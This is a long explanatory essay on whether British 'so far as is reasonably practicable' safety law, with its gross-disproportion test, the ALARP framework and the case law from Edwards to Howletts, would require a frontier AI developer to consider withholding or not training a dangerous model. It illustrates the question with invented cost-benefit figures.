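# Whether not training or not releasing a frontier AI model counts as a reasonably practicable safeguard

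## What "reasonably practicable" means and why the question arises

British health and safety law requires anyone whose work creates a risk to reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable". This person or company, known as the duty-holder, must take every measure that would lower the risk unless the burden of doing so is out of all proportion to the benefit. Engineers and inspectors have applied this standard for decades to mines, oil platforms and nuclear power stations. Applying it to artificial intelligence would raise a difficulty that seldom arises in factories, because the most effective measure might be not to train the model or not to release it.

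Suppose a developer has just trained a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability so far reached. Tests show that the model could help an attacker design a pathogen. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, filters what users send and receive, watches accounts for signs of misuse and guards the model's files against theft. It looks for further safeguards and finds none. Its staff still think there is a non-negligible chance that someone could use the model to kill a great many people. Keeping the model inside the company would remove much of the remaining risk. If the developer had a legal duty to do everything reasonably practicable, would it have to consider withholding the model, and then withhold it unless it could show that the loss from doing so was too great?

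### The test in Edwards

The usual reading of "reasonably practicable" comes from the Court of Appeal's 1949 ruling in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case brought by a miner's widow. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every "travelling road", a passage that miners use to get about underground. As a 2017 note on the case by the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr explains, the duty was absolute, and an owner who breached it could escape civil liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to avoid the breach. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice that the measure would involve, "whether in money, time or trouble". An owner has a defence if they can show "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

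So the burden of proof fell on the owner, not the widow. The balance also favoured safety, since an owner could not refuse a measure merely because it cost somewhat more than it was worth.

The main statute today, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, attaches the same qualification, "so far as is reasonably practicable", to its general duties. Lawyers shorten the phrase to SFAIRP. Risk specialists more often use ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", for the level of risk left once every reasonably practicable measure is in place. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, treats the two terms as interchangeable outside formal legal drafting. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, gives two easy cases: spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that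 could kill 150 people plainly is not.

### Gross disproportion as a number

For the cases in between, it helps to write the test as a rule. Let S be the sacrifice, V the value in money of the risk that the measure removes, and D the disproportion factor, the ratio above which the duty-holder may refuse. The duty-holder must take the measure unless

S / V > D.

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, D is 1. Under Edwards it is higher, but HSE notes in its principles for such analyses that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and that it has no formula of its own. It does have rules of thumb, which go back to its evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. A duty-holder must therefore spend more per unit of risk removed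 when the risk is larger.

Calculating V requires a monetary value for a life saved, or more exactly for a small reduction in many people's chance of dying. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE's account of how it makes decisions, put the value of preventing one death at about £1 million, and twice that for cancer. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 150 people, and a new valve would remove that chance for the plant's remaining 30 years. The valve would prevent 0.45 of a death on average, which is worth £450,000 without discounting future years. The owner must fit it at any price up to £900,000 if D is 2, or up to £4.5 million if D is 10.

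Inspectors seldom need to weigh risk against sacrifice directly. They usually compare what a duty-holder has done with relevant good practice, meaning the standards that HSE has already recognised as satisfying the law. A cost-benefit analysis can never be the sole argument for refusing a measure. Frontier AI has no comparable body of recognised practice. HSE also does not accept a precaution as the legal standard just because a few firms have adopted it, so by that reasoning one developer's decision to keep a model private would not bind the others. Where there is no established good practice, the duty-holder has to compare risk with sacrifice from first principles.

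For the developer with the dangerous model, the result of the comparison depends heavily on how likely release is to lead to an attack. Suppose that withholding release would cost £500 million and that the attack the developer fears would kill 100,000 people. If release adds a one-in-a-million chance of the attack, the expected toll is a tenth of a death, worth £100,000 at HSE's 2001 figure. Even with D at 10, the developer need not give up more than £1 million, so it may release the model. If the added chance is one in a thousand, the expected toll is 100 deaths, the limit rises to £1 billion, and the developer must withhold the model. HSE expects duty-holders to vary their assumptions and check whether the conclusion changes. Here it does, and no accident record for such models is long enough to show which probability is closer to the truth.

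The £500 million figure is also open to argument. When HSE weighs regulations, it counts the costs that duty-holders unavoidably incur, including lost productivity, and disregards whether they can afford them. This works well for a machine guard, because the factory keeps making its goods and the calculation never has to include their value to buyers. But if the measure is to withhold the product, buyers go without it. Counting their loss could make the sacrifice many times larger than the developer's own, while ignoring it might mean the developer has to withhold a model that would have done far more good than harm.

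Even the starting point is uncertain. HSE normally begins with the present situation in the duty-holder's business and asks what further measures could improve on it. If a model is trained but unreleased, nobody outside the company can use it yet. One could therefore argue that withholding release is not a measure, because it leaves things as they are, and that release is what needs justifying. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors of major hazards, also tells them to offset any risk that a measure transfers to other people. That could count against withholding if, for instance, hospitals or network defenders would have used the model to protect someone.

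### A test under revision

The form of D may soon change. A judgment in the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) described gross disproportion as "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", because the statute requires an employer only to do what is reasonably practicable. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025), a note from the law firm Burges Salmon, links that remark to a recommendation by the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a review panel commissioned by the British prime minister. The panel wanted new regulations to drop the word "grossly" and use a test of what is proportionate, given the level of risk. Burges Salmon was not a neutral observer, since it had proposed a substantively identical test to the panel.

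The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) criticised practice as much as wording, saying that companies and regulators had come to focus on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable". Its example is a reactor design that kept its spent-fuel pool on an upper deck, as reactors of that type normally do. Some inspectors challenged this, and one alternative put to the designers was a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after much time and money had been spent.

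The panel had wanted to replace the test, but ministers chose to define it instead. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised a statutory definition of "grossly disproportionate" for the nuclear industry, aiming to finish it before the end of 2026. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that by 30 September some of the wider package's promised clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

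The wording could decide a case like the developer's. A plain test of proportionality would presumably lower D towards 1. In the one-in-a-thousand example, the sacrifice is five times the value of the risk removed, so the developer must withhold the model if D is 10 but may release it if D is 1, 2 or 3.

### Where ALARP sits in the tolerability diagram

ALARP is part of a larger scheme, which HSE draws as a triangle with risk increasing from bottom to top. The vertical scale covers both the danger to any one person and "societal concerns", such as the public reaction to an accident that kills many people at once. Two lines divide the triangle into three regions.

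- **Unacceptable**, at the top. HSE would rule out an activity here whatever its benefits, unless someone can modify it to bring the risk down or there are exceptional reasons for keeping it.
- **Tolerable**, in the middle. People put up with these risks for the sake of benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided that duty-holders assess them properly, keep them as low as reasonably practicable and review them from time to time.
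- **Broadly acceptable**, at the bottom. These risks are comparable to the ones people treat as trivial in daily life, and HSE would not usually press for more.

ALARP applies mainly in the middle region, although strictly the legal duty extends to the bottom region too, where a duty-holder must still take any remaining reasonably practicable measure. HSE gives indicative figures for the boundaries for risks of death, but it describes the diagram as a conceptual model and accepts that the boundaries may move with time and circumstance. HSE is now reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but says it does not intend to change the principles behind the diagram.

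"Tolerable" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A risk is tolerable if society is willing to live with it in return for certain benefits, confident that someone is controlling it. The benefits of an activity therefore explain why its risk is tolerated, but they have no obvious place in the ALARP calculation, which weighs the burden of a measure against the risk it removes. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce makes this point about nuclear power, and adds that regulators have sometimes stretched the word "trouble" in the Edwards formula to judge whether a nuclear plant should keep operating at all. If regulators can weigh closing a plant, it is not obvious why they could not also weigh keeping a model private.

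In explaining why ALARP does not mean zero risk, HSE's staff guide states that nobody can entirely eliminate the risk from an activity "unless the activity is stopped". This remark can support either side, because it can be read as treating stopping as the last and most drastic risk-reduction measure or as something other than a risk-reduction measure.

Some fields of law have a separate test, called justification, under which an activity may be carried on only if it does more good than harm. The leading example is radiation protection, which also has rules on how low to keep exposures and limits on how much any one person may receive.

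### No such duty yet for frontier models

No law currently appears to apply ALARP to frontier models as such, though the 1974 Act does cover some uses of AI. HSE (2026) recorded in its January board minutes that duty-holders must already identify and manage workplace risks from using AI. The Act also protects the public from work activities, so a lawyer might try to stretch it to cover a developer in Britain whose model endangered people elsewhere in the country. But HSE describes its AI work mostly in terms of machinery and the industries it regulates, and it is still developing its approach.

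Rules aimed at frontier developers use other language. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes how the EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of the most capable general-purpose models based on the models' computing power and capability, as well as where they are deployed. Developers have also written rules for themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve published policies in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all of which aim to keep risk at an acceptable level. A developer can satisfy such a policy once the risk is low enough, whereas an ALARP duty would require it to keep going for as long as another measure was worth taking.

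ALARP might still come to apply to frontier AI through safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Companies in some hazardous industries must submit one, and HSE can require it to show that the controls satisfy ALARP. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases to AI developers and regulators, partly to inform decisions about whether to deploy a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that these cases should draw more heavily on the methods of established safety-critical industries. A government that followed this advice on the British model would have to decide what "every reasonably practicable measure" includes.

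There are four main answers. The first is that withholding, delaying or giving up a model is a measure like any other, which the developer must take unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. The second takes the activity as given, so the duty governs how a developer builds and releases models, and the political system decides whether anyone should. The third adds a justification test, under which someone first decides whether the model does more good than harm, and the reasonably practicable standard applies only to models that pass. The fourth sets a fixed limit on risk and forbids any model that exceeds it, however large the model's benefits or the sacrifice of giving it up.

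## The case for counting "do not build it" as a safeguard

Safety engineers rank their options in a hierarchy of controls, which starts with avoiding the danger altogether. In paragraph 84 of *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE puts "measures or alternatives that will avoid the hazard in the first place" at the top. Measures that only reduce the risk come lower down, for cases where there is no viable alternative to accepting the hazard. In HSE's example, a company that stores a flammable substance should consider not storing it, using less of it or using something safer before it looks for better ways to store it. By that reasoning, a developer should ask whether to have the model at all before it turns to measures lower in the order, such as refusal training and account monitoring.

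Some regulations give this order legal force. The Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations require employers to prevent exposure. HSE explains that employers can do this by, for example, not using the substance or substituting a less hazardous one. They may turn to controls such as ventilation only where prevention is not reasonably practicable, and to protective equipment only where those controls are not reasonably practicable either. So the law already applies the phrase "reasonably practicable" to doing without something. The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 cover workplace risks more generally, and HSE's summary of the accompanying prevention principles starts with eliminating risks and combating them at source.

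These rules don't settle whether giving up an activity counts as a safeguard, because a factory that gives up a solvent usually goes on making the same product. HSE goes further in paragraph 85, where it says that the existence of controls does not by itself entitle anyone to pursue an activity, especially if estimates of the risk are very uncertain. It adds that regulators often give more weight to how bad the consequences could be than to how likely they are, and cites the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. The risks of frontier models are also very uncertain, and the consequences could be severe.

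British regulators have sometimes acted on this principle. The Carcinogenic Substances Regulations 1967 banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain. HSE says the ban remains because alternatives exist and the effort of controlling the risk would be disproportionate. It also says its nuclear inspectors would refuse to license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. But manufacturers could use other chemicals and electricity companies could use other reactors, and the state made both decisions, not the companies. HSE also considers more in its own assessments than a company has to, and it leaves Parliament to decide whether some activities should go ahead.

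Supporters of the first position can reply that the test in Edwards has no exception for drastic measures. Giving up a product is usually a very large sacrifice, but the test already accounts for that.

### Inherently safer design

Chemical engineers make a similar argument. Trevor Kletz, who did much to establish the idea of inherently safer design, summed it up in the title of his 1978 article "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Applied to AI, the argument is that nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist, whereas filters can fail and guards can make mistakes.

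Stephens and Round (2017), in *Integrating ALARP and Inherent Safety into Fast-Track Design*, describe a procedure they tried on an engineering project run by the contractor Amec Foster Wheeler. Engineers had to justify any choice other than the inherently safest option, which needed no further ALARP assessment. Applied to AI, this procedure would require a developer to justify releasing a model but not holding it back.

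Their paper also shows why the question has to come early. On many projects the safety team assesses ALARP near the end, when the design is largely fixed and the safest options would mean undoing months of work. In the trial, engineers considered safety from the start, and whenever Stephens and Round could tell which option was inherently safest, the project had adopted it. They compared the trial with only two other projects, which differed in many ways, so the result is suggestive at best. Cost is another reason to ask early. HSE notes that refusing permission for new housing beside a chemical plant costs relatively little compared with making existing housing safer. Similarly, a developer that decides against a model before training it saves the cost of training, which it can't recover afterwards.

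The analogy's weakness is that inherently safer design normally assumes something will be built. Stephens and Round reproduce three versions of the hierarchy. Two begin with eliminating hazards "by design", which implies that there will be something to design. In the third, Britain's nuclear regulator tells designers to keep harmful substances to the minimum that the facility needs for its "required function", so a nuclear power station can reduce its stock of fuel but must still have some.

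Much therefore depends on how one describes a frontier model's function. If its function is to answer students' chemistry questions, an older model could probably do this, and forgoing the new one looks like ordinary substitution. If its function is to solve problems that no existing model can solve, there is no substitute, and the inherently safer choice might be to train it without material about pathogens.

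### How writers on AI have used ALARP

Most writers who apply ALARP to AI either omit non-deployment from their list of measures or deal with it elsewhere. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* follows the hierarchy by putting hazard elimination first, but says elimination may not always be possible for systems this complex. Its other options are to change how developers design or operate the model and to make the consequences less severe, for instance by limiting who can use it. In its example about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the dangerous knowledge comes from training data too vast to clean completely, so the developer trains the model on human feedback and then adds further guardrails. The example does not include keeping the model private, and the paper says whoever is responsible for the risk may deploy the model once reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate.

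*Clear, Compelling Arguments* also raises the problem that the severity of the harm appears infinite if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The paper offers ALARP as a way to ease this problem, but that works only if withholding the model is not one of the measures. If it is, withholding removes an infinite risk, no finite sacrifice can be disproportionate to that risk, and ALARP forbids release.

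Other papers treat refusing to build or release a model as what happens when safeguards have failed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) discusses ALARP as a way to decide how much risk to accept. It lists deployment, delay, restriction and further mitigation as alternatives a developer must choose between, and says that a developer should mitigate further, halt deployment or recall the model if the risk is still unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a scheme like HSE's triangle, with ALARP applying below an upper limit. A developer might have to hold back a model whose risk was too high under either view, but if refusal counts as a safeguard, it would also have to consider holding back a model whose risk was tolerable.

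*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety policies partly on whether they promise to pause development when controls fall short. One framework scores 10% on this because it makes external release depend on an internal review but does not clearly commit the company to stop development.

Counting non-deployment as a measure would fill a gap in the ALARP test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that showing a system to be acceptably safe typically means showing that its risk is both tolerable and ALARP. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) suggests that ALARP may be too strict for new technologies, since it can demand improvements to a system that is already safe enough, but also too lax, since there may be no practicable way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If non-deployment counts as a measure, the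 developer always has one effective way to reduce the risk.

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) includes not using AI among the options for finding defects in X-rays of welds. The team, which included HSE staff, compared three options: a human inspector checks every image, an image classifier checks every image, or the classifier checks them all and passes those that seem to show the more serious defects to an inspector. The table gives the expected cost per image, including repairs and the consequences of missed defects.

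| True state of the weld | Inspector only | Model only | Model, then inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

Not using the model is the cheapest option for a defective weld. If the three defects are equally common, combining the model with an inspector becomes cheaper than using an inspector alone once about 84.5% of welds are sound. These figures are biased in the inspector's favour because Di Francesco and colleagues assume the inspector never makes a mistake. Still, they treat not using the model as an ordinary option with a cost, which is easy because someone inspects the weld either way. They also say that risk is ALARP once further checks on the model would cost more than they are worth, which in effect sets D at 1.

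### What follows if forgoing counts

Forgoing a model means deciding permanently not to train it or not to release it. Some invented figures can illustrate what ALARP would then require. A model would bring benefits worth £30 billion but, even with every other safeguard in place, would cause 2,000 deaths on average. At £2 million per death, a round figure that allows for rising prices since HSE's £1 million in 2001, the expected harm is £4 billion. The disproportion factor is 10, the highest of HSE's rules of thumb.

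Forgoing this model would sacrifice £30 billion of benefits to remove £4 billion of harm, a ratio of 7.5. That is less than 10, so the sacrifice is not grossly disproportionate and the developer must forgo the model. Under a plain comparison of benefits and harm, however, the developer could go ahead, because the benefits exceed the harm by £26 billion.

The general result is simple. Write B for the model's benefits and H for the expected harm that remains after all other safeguards. The sacrifice in forgoing the model is B and the risk removed is H, so the model survives ALARP only if

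B / H > D.

A justification test requires only

B / H > 1.

If the ratio of benefits to expected harm lies between 1 and D, ALARP would forbid the model even though it would do more good than harm. With £4 billion of expected harm and D at 10, the benefits would have to exceed £40 billion for ALARP to allow it.

Ordinary industries seldom come near this zone, which may help explain why the question rarely arises. HSE put a construction employee's annual risk of dying in a work accident in the late 1990s at about 1 in 17,000. At £1 million per death, that is £59 of expected harm per worker per year. Leaving aside injuries and illness, construction passes the test even with D at 10 if each worker produces more than £590 of benefit a year. A frontier model could do much worse, because even a small chance of an enormous death toll makes the expected harm large.

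Supporters can defend the strict result as a matter of consistency. The rule that a developer must adopt a safeguard unless S / V is greater than D can be put another way: it must adopt any safeguard that increases

B − D × H.

Forgoing the model reduces both B and H to zero, so its score is zero. The invented model scores 30 − (10 × 4), or −10, so forgoing it is better. If forgoing a model counts as a measure, ALARP becomes a single rule, which is to choose the option with the highest score. If it doesn't count, the law requires the developer to weigh harm at ten times its monetary value when choosing safeguards, but to give it no weight when deciding whether to go ahead.

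### Three ways to respond

Someone who thinks it absurd to forbid a model with a net benefit of £26 billion could keep D at 10 for ordinary safeguards and set it at 1 for forgoing the model. The model would then be allowed, and ALARP would give the same result as a justification test for this one decision. HSE has no fixed formula for D, so one could argue for this.

But a severe restriction can be almost the same as forgoing the model. Suppose the developer could offer the model to only 1% of its intended users, and that this would cut both benefits and harm by 99%. The restriction would sacrifice £29.7 billion of benefits to remove £3.96 billion of harm. The ratio is again 7.5, so with D at 10 the developer must impose the restriction. That leaves £300 million of benefits and £40 million of harm, and with D at 1 for forgoing, the developer may release the model to those few users. The rule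 thus permits release but removes nearly all of the model's value. Lawmakers could also set D at 1 for severe restrictions and long delays, but they would then have to say where an ordinary safeguard ends, and developers would have a reason to describe any expensive safeguard as a partial abandonment of the product.

Another response is to count only the developer's own loss, since HSE looks at the costs that duty-holders incur. This makes the result stricter. If the developer would earn £5 billion of the £30 billion, forgoing the model costs it £5 billion and removes £4 billion of harm. The ratio falls to 1.25, so the developer must forgo the model even if D is 2. If it would earn only £3 billion, it must do so even if D is 1, although everyone else would gain £27 billion from the model. When HSE weighs its own regulations, it counts reduced choice for consumers and businesses as a cost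 of banning a product. A developer's calculation would need to count customers' losses in a similar way.

The result also depends on how the calculation treats deaths that the model would prevent. So far they have been part of the £30 billion of benefits. Counting them on the risk side instead reduces the harm that forgoing the model would remove, which can change the answer. Suppose £2 billion of the benefits consists of deaths prevented, perhaps through better medicine. Forgoing the model would then sacrifice £28 billion to remove a net £2 billion of harm. That ratio of 14 is high enough that forgoing the model would not be required. Anything above about £1.1 billion would be enough for the same result, or roughly 560 deaths prevented against the 2,000 caused.

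HSE's guidance gives some support both for counting the lives a model saves and for leaving them out. Its instruction to offset transferred risks suggests subtracting those lives from the harm. But HSE also says that a railway operator setting fares need not consider whether higher prices would push passengers into cars, which are more dangerous, because the operator controls only one of the many things that affect that choice. A developer has about as little control over whether a hospital uses its model well. It also has little control over attackers, so it would be odd to count the deaths they cause and leave out the deaths that doctors prevent.

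A supporter could also accept the strict result, at least for catastrophic risks, partly because D provides a margin for error. If D is 10, a model passes only if its benefits are at least ten times the estimated harm. Estimates for frontier models could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the developer making them stands to gain from a favourable answer. HSE already calls for stricter measures as uncertainty grows, particularly where the consequences could be irreversible or affect future generations.

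If the estimates are right, society loses £26 billion of net benefit through this caution. Analysts also risk being cautious twice if they choose pessimistic probabilities and then multiply the harm by ten.

This response also needs an account of what makes a risk catastrophic, because the £4 billion figure doesn't distinguish catastrophic risks from others. An average of 2,000 deaths could come from thousands of small incidents that are almost certain to happen, or from a 1 in 500 chance that a million people die. H is the same in both cases, but only the second is a catastrophe. HSE's practice gives some basis for treating them differently, because HSE gives extra weight to the consequences of disasters such as a major explosion in a built-up area.

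## The case that safety law takes the activity as given

These difficulties go away if the duty covers only how a developer trains, guards and sells its models, and leaves the political system to decide whether anyone should build them. ALARP could then never forbid a model that would do more good than harm.

### What HSE leaves to Parliament

Paragraph 68 of *Reducing risks, protecting people* deals with disputes that are only partly about safety. HSE gives the example of people who object to a new airport because it would spoil a scenic spot or lower the value of their homes, while others get the benefit. In such cases, HSE may consider only whether the measures protecting workers and the public are adequate, and leave "whether the activity should be entertained in the first place" to the political system. For nuclear power, HSE considered which safeguards power stations needed and how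 operators should use them, and left Parliament to weigh the benefits against the risks.

Dividing the work like this makes sense because how much risk one group may impose on another for its own benefit is largely a question of fairness. Safety engineers have no special knowledge of that question and no mandate to answer it. A frontier model raises the same question if its users benefit from it while strangers bear the risk of an engineered epidemic.

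HSE also expects companies to assess a narrower range of risks than it considers itself. According to paragraph 80, an employer's legally required risk assessment is "confined in scope to the conduct of the undertaking" and usually concentrates on harm to individuals and on what good practice requires, whereas HSE's own assessments may consider effects on society as a whole. Appendix 3 adds that a company need only address societal concerns by taking the measures that regulations and official guidance set out for it. The harms people fear most from frontier models are societal. If regulators had set out no such measures for these models, a developer would not have to work out for itself how much catastrophic risk society will tolerate.

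Under the same appendix, an assessment normally starts from the present situation, which makes the business itself the baseline and every safeguard a change to it. Where this is impossible, HSE starts from an option it already knows to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice, and asks what more the company could do. For a new model, the baseline might then be release with the industry's usual safeguards. This would avoid the problem that an unreleased model starts out safer than a released one, although withholding the model could still be one of the further measures considered.

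These passages are weaker support than they first appear. HSE wrote the document to explain its own decisions and says that it is not guidance for duty-holders, let alone law. Paragraph 68 concerns disputes in which health and safety is "not a prime consideration". Safety would be the main consideration for a model that might help someone kill a great many people, though the nuclear example suggests that HSE applies the principle more widely. And in paragraph 78 HSE lists "whether a hazard should be entertained at all" among the things it may assess itself. So HSE accepts that safety regulation can cover whether an activity should exist, even though it says a company's own assessment would not usually go that far.

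### The flooded factory

The courts have considered whether an employer should have stopped work altogether. The best-known case is *Latimer v AEC*, which the House of Lords decided in 1953. On 31 August 1950 an exceptionally heavy storm flooded a factory in Southall that covered 15 acres and employed about 4,000 people. The water mixed with an oily coolant from channels in the floor and left a slippery film as it drained away. The company set 40 men to clean up, found 24 volunteers to carry on between shifts and spread all the sawdust it had, about three tons, but this did not cover the whole floor. Latimer, who came in with the night shift, slipped while loading a heavy barrel on to a trolley, and the barrel crushed his ankle.

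The trial judge, Mr Justice Pilcher, rejected every specific fault Latimer had alleged. He still awarded Latimer £550 because he thought a reasonable employer would have closed the factory, or at least the dangerous part of it, before the night shift began. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and all five Law Lords upheld its decision.

The Lords' reasons were too narrow to establish that an employer need not stop work to make it safe. Latimer had never alleged that the factory should have closed, none of his witnesses said so, and his lawyers never put the idea to the company's witnesses. It came up only in the closing speech of the company's counsel. Lord Porter said that there was therefore no material for judging whether a partial closure was possible, or how far it would have held up the rest of the works. Lord Asquith, who had set out the "gross disproportion" test in Edwards four years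 earlier, called the evidence on how onerous closure would have been "non-existent". He also thought the risk was small, because there was often some grease about and Latimer knew of no earlier accident from it. Lord Oaksey agreed with the result "not without doubt", and said that if a jury had found the company negligent, the Court of Appeal could not properly have overturned the verdict.

On the point of principle, the case helps those who count stopping as a safeguard. Lord Tucker accepted that "such a drastic step may be required" of a reasonably prudent employer if the danger is grave enough. Lord Reid agreed with him entirely, and none of the other Lords suggested that closure could never be required. *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive* (2007), from the trade-union research institute ETUI-REHS, uses the case as an example of cost-benefit reasoning and describes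 the Lords as weighing a simple fracture against the economic loss from a shutdown, although nobody had told them how large that loss would be.

Latimer was also a negligence case, so the injured man had to prove that a reasonable employer would have closed the factory. Under a duty like the one in Edwards, the employer has the burden of proof, so missing evidence about the cost of closing would count against the employer instead of the worker.

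The choice of test could change the result even with full evidence. Suppose 1,000 people worked that night, each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury like Latimer's, and we value each injury at the £550 he won at trial. The expected harm is one injury, or £550. If sending everyone home would have cost £2,000, the company could stay open under a plain comparison of cost and expected harm. With a disproportion factor of 10, it could stay open only if closing cost more than £5,500, so it would have had to send the night shift home.

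### Duties that take no account of cost

Two years after Latimer, the House of Lords enforced a safety duty even though it put a grindstone out of use. The Factories Act 1937 required owners to fence every dangerous part of any machinery securely, unless its position or construction already made it just as safe. A grindstone is useless if workers cannot reach the grinding surface, and ICLR's *John Summers & Sons Ld. v. Frost* (1955), a law reporter's summary of the case, records that compliance with the Act made the machine unusable.

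The ruling also shows how far courts may go to protect workers. Judges normally read criminal statutes narrowly. In Latimer, Lord Porter had warned that "employers are not lightly to be made criminals" when explaining why an absolute duty to maintain floors did not extend to a temporary film of oil on them. The case note *John Summers and Sons Ltd v Frost* records that the courts have not let the normal rule of narrow reading prevent safety statutes from protecting workers.

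So a court need not reject a reading of a safety statute because it would end some activity. But the fencing duty in Summers did not contain the words "reasonably practicable", so the company could not argue that losing the grindstone was too great a sacrifice. Nor did the Lords have to decide whether giving up a machine is one of the measures an employer must weigh. If Parliament imposed an absolute duty to prevent catastrophic misuse of a frontier model, Summers would be a useful precedent for enforcing it against a developer that could comply only by withholding the model, but it is much less useful for interpreting a qualified duty.

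Where older duties were limited to what was reasonably practicable, judges tended to take the work as given. In the 1938 House of Lords case *Coltness Iron Co v Sharp*, a mining company had left some gearing unfenced for a few minutes during a repair. Lord Atkin called this the "only means of effecting necessary repairs" and held that avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable. Lord Macmillan added that a fence would have prevented anyone from watching the gearing during its test run. Neither judge considered whether the company could have done without the machine.

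In *Marshall v Gotham*, the owners of a gypsum mine had a duty to make the roof secure so far as was reasonably practicable. ICLR's *Marshall v. Gotham Co. Ld* (1952) describes how a hidden fracture in the rock brought down part of the roof and killed a miner. The owners had tested the roof by tapping it but had not propped it up. The parties disputed whether props were needed, and in 1954 the House of Lords found for the owners. Leaving the gypsum in the ground would have removed the danger completely, but that precaution was not in dispute.

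These cases show what lawyers and judges treated as normal, which is some evidence, though not strong evidence, of how they understood the duty. A claimant's lawyer has little reason to argue for closing a mine when a cheaper precaution would have saved the miner, and a few minutes' exposure in a place where only the repairman was likely to go could hardly have justified giving up the machinery.

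### Work and the manner of doing it

The wording of the 1974 Act more directly supports the view that the law takes the activity as given. Section 3, as quoted in a judgment published by The National Archives about an airport passenger's injury, requires every employer "to conduct his undertaking in such a way as to ensure" the public's safety so far as is reasonably practicable. The natural reading is that the employer already has an undertaking, meaning a business or other enterprise, and that the duty governs how he runs it. Similarly, the Isle of Man Government's *Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974*, the island's version of the statute, refers to risks from "the manner of conducting an undertaking".

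The High Court relied on this distinction in a 1996 case about tigers. John Aspinall encouraged keepers at his two zoos in Kent to bond with dangerous animals. After tigers at one of the zoos, Howletts, killed a keeper named Trevor Smith, Canterbury City Council banned staff from entering the tigers' cages. The Independent reported that Aspinall threatened to close Howletts if the ban stayed, and that Smith's father was among nearly 1,000 people who wrote to the council to oppose it. The Independent's *Aspinall relief at tiger cage victory* reported that an industrial tribunal lifted the ban by a majority. The council then took the case to the High Court.

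The court sided with the zoo, although the council had a strong argument because the relevant code of practice told keepers to stay out of the enclosure. According to the case note *Langridge, Canterbury City Council v Howletts and Port Lympne Estates*, the court held that safety legislation cannot dictate what work people may do, because the Act is "properly concerned with the manner of its doing". This is the most direct authority for the view that the law takes the activity as given. A developer could argue that releasing a new model is its work, and that an inspector may tell it how to release the model but not whether to release it.

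It is hard to separate the work from the way it is done. The council could say that the zoo's work was keeping tigers and that going into the cage was one way of doing it. The zoo, Howletts, could say that its work was keeping tigers in close contact with people, which requires going into the cage. Howletts won because the court accepted something like the second description. If every business could describe its work so narrowly, safety duties would never require much. A manufacturer could say that its work was making paint with a particular toxic solvent, and the duty to consider a safer substitute would then have no effect.

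The judge did not give employers that much freedom. He said that an activity which looks dangerous by ordinary standards may have "a legitimacy which justifies it". This suggests that a court must be satisfied that the activity is worth its danger. The danger at Howletts also fell mainly on the keepers, and the zoo's case was about what keepers should be free to do, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous model puts strangers at risk. A higher court could distinguish Howletts on that ground or decline to follow it.

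Prosecutions of other zoos have been about locks and gates. In 2013 a Sumatran tiger killed Sarah McClay, a keeper at South Lakes Safari Zoo in Cumbria, after passing through two sliding gates and a door with a defective bolt. *Zoo fined 297 500 for safety failings*, a note by the law firm CMS, reports that the zoo was fined £297,500. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Court Summary* of another tiger case lists precautions such as interlocks on the gates, warning signs and brightly painted counterweights to show keepers whether a gate was open. Neither account describes keeping tigers as the offence. A working lock would have prevented most of the risk that removing the tigers would have prevented, so there was no need to consider removing them.

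The 2006 criminal case *R v HTM* arose after two men died moving a lighting tower at roadworks. The tower could extend to 9.1 metres, but the power cables above it were 7.5 metres from the ground. ETUI-REHS complained that the Court of Appeal let the employer rely on training and instructions without asking whether it should have used shorter towers or laid out the site differently. But CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act* explains that the judges were settling points of law before the trial. They held that an employer may use safe systems of work, training and instructions as part of its defence, and did not have to decide which other precautions this employer should have taken. The precautions ETUI-REHS had in mind would also have let the roadworks continue.

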